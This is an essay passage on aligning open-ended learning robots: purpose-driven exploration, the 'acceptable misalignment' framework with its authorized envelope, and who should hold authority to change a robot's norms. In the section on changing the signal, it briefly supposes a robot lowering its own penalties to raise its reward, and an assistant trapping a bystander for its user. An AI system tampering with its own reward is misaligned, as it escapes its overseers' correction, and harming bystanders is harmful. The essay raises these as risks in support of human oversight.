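A norm limits what a robot may do, but a robot that sets its own goals also needs guidance about which goals are worth pursuing. Researchers on the EU-funded PILLAR-Robots project study open-ended learning, in which robots driven by curiosity and similar motives invent their own goals and keep learning new skills. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* that much of what such a robot learns may be useless to its owner. They propose giving the robot a purpose, which it represents internally as a "desire" that directs its exploration.

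*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) describes one version. The user says what the robot is for, software converts the speech to text, and the robot identifies the objects around it. A language model then selects the objects relevant to that purpose, and the robot explores those more. If someone tells the parcel robot to get ready for the morning deliveries, it might practise with trolleys and labels rather than office plants.

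The user can change this purpose by speaking, while the robot's general drive to learn stays the same. This makes a purpose easier to update than a built-in reward for particular goals. But it gives less protection, because a purpose makes some goals more attractive without forbidding harmful ways of reaching them. A robot practising with trolleys might still leave them in a doorway. The robot also keeps the skills it learned for an earlier purpose and can still use them after the purpose changes.

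Baldassarre and colleagues identify three open problems. The robot's desire may not match the user's purpose, the robot must connect an abstract purpose to concrete goals, and it must choose between competing desires. Designers face the first problem with any value signal.

### Is full alignment impossible?

According to van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper from the same project, nobody can fully align an open-ended learning robot with human values. They consider two ways to try. The first is to build a robot that is itself a moral agent. They doubt that anyone knows how, since this might require something like consciousness, and such a robot might not share our values anyway. The second is to give the robot a set of values, and here they see four obstacles:

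- Not everyone can take part in choosing the values, so someone has to choose for others.
- A short list of values leaves much to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- Values change over time.
- Engineers may be unable to encode values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

They add that a robot could match our values very closely and still learn something unacceptable. Developers should therefore ask when the remaining risk is acceptable, and the paper sets three conditions for accepting it.

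The risk must be *limited*, which depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm is reversible. Small risks can also add up. If each of 5,000 robots blocks someone for 10 seconds a day, people lose almost 14 hours a day in total.

The risk must be justified, which depends partly on who bears it and who had the power to accept it. Workers may put up with a robot only because they have no alternative, and van Lier and colleagues don't count that as ethical acceptability.

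Finally, the judgement must be *modifiable*. Van Lier and colleagues illustrate this with a playground that was safe until hotter summers made the equipment burn children's skin.

Their framework introduces robots in four stages. Developers first make the robot reliable and ensure its appearance doesn't suggest abilities it lacks. A group of experts then decides where it may work. Next it learns in an organisation such as a hospital, where staff and others affected phase out unwanted behaviour, and the behaviour they accept becomes an "authorized envelope". Only then may the robot go into private homes, where it can learn within that envelope.

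The reasons given for thinking full alignment is impossible do not fully support that conclusion. Disagreement does rule out one kind of full alignment. If half the staff want the door held open and half want it clear, no robot can satisfy everyone, but a robot could still follow a decision procedure that both halves accept. Because values change, a fixed set of values will fail, but an updated set might not. Encoding values is a serious difficulty, but it does not prove that full alignment is impossible.

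The practical conclusion holds even without the stronger claim. Nobody can currently guarantee that a learning robot will keep to every norm, so people have to decide how much risk to accept. But that decision faces most of the same obstacles, since someone has to choose the experts, and the experts have to decide which harms matter most. The framework moves these disputes from the robot's design to human institutions, where people can at least see and reopen them.

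A more serious gap is that the envelope has to control what the robot learns at home, but the paper doesn't specify how. If the envelope relies on a value signal, that signal can fail in unfamiliar homes like any other. Van Lier and colleagues also propose no experiment to test the framework, and they leave open who should oversee the stages, what laws would enforce them, and whether the framework suits systems without robot bodies, such as those based on language models.

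### Who should be able to change the signal?

Letting the robot decide would allow the fastest updates, even when nobody has noticed a problem. But Bailey's Ents changed their rewards according to what helped them reproduce, and a robot that can lower its own penalties could raise its reward by doing so. The robot could still report that a rule seems outdated and let someone else decide.

The people around the robot have a better claim. They know the local customs and feel the effects, and an approach based on sanctions lets them influence the robot without holding an official position. But this approach gives more influence to those who complain most and none to people who can't complain, such as a sleeping patient. A vote would count people more equally, though a majority could still burden a minority.

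In a private home, the robot's user seems the natural person to decide how its norms should change, since they live with the results and can explain what they want. But users may want things at other people's expense, as when an assistant helps its user by trapping a bystander. An employer has a similar conflict of interest. The building manager sees how the whole building works and answers for accidents, but also gains from every extra delivery. Letting the manager alone relax the doorway rule would place a burden on the people in the doorway that they never accepted.

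Developers are the most likely to know which edits will break something, and they can test a change before releasing it. But they have products to sell, know little about each building, and can spread one mistake to every robot at once. Governments can protect people whom neither the developer nor the employer represents, and can enforce their decisions. But laws change slowly, and a government with unjust laws could have robots enforce them. Van Lier and colleagues' mix of experts and stakeholders brings more kinds of knowledge to the decision, but it takes time, and whoever selects the members has much of the power.

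Each of these answers has a different weakness, so it makes sense to divide the authority. The law could set limits that no building may relax, the manager and staff could jointly set local rules within those limits, and the developer could test each change but not decide what it should be. Keeping the old version of each norm and a record of who changed it would let people reverse mistakes.

The division could also depend on whether the change adds or lifts a restriction. Anyone affected might be allowed to impose a temporary restriction, while lifting one would need the agreement of those it protects. But restrictions can also do harm. If any visitor could ban the robot from a ward, the robot might fail to deliver a patient's medicine, so temporary bans would need a time limit and someone on duty who could overrule them.
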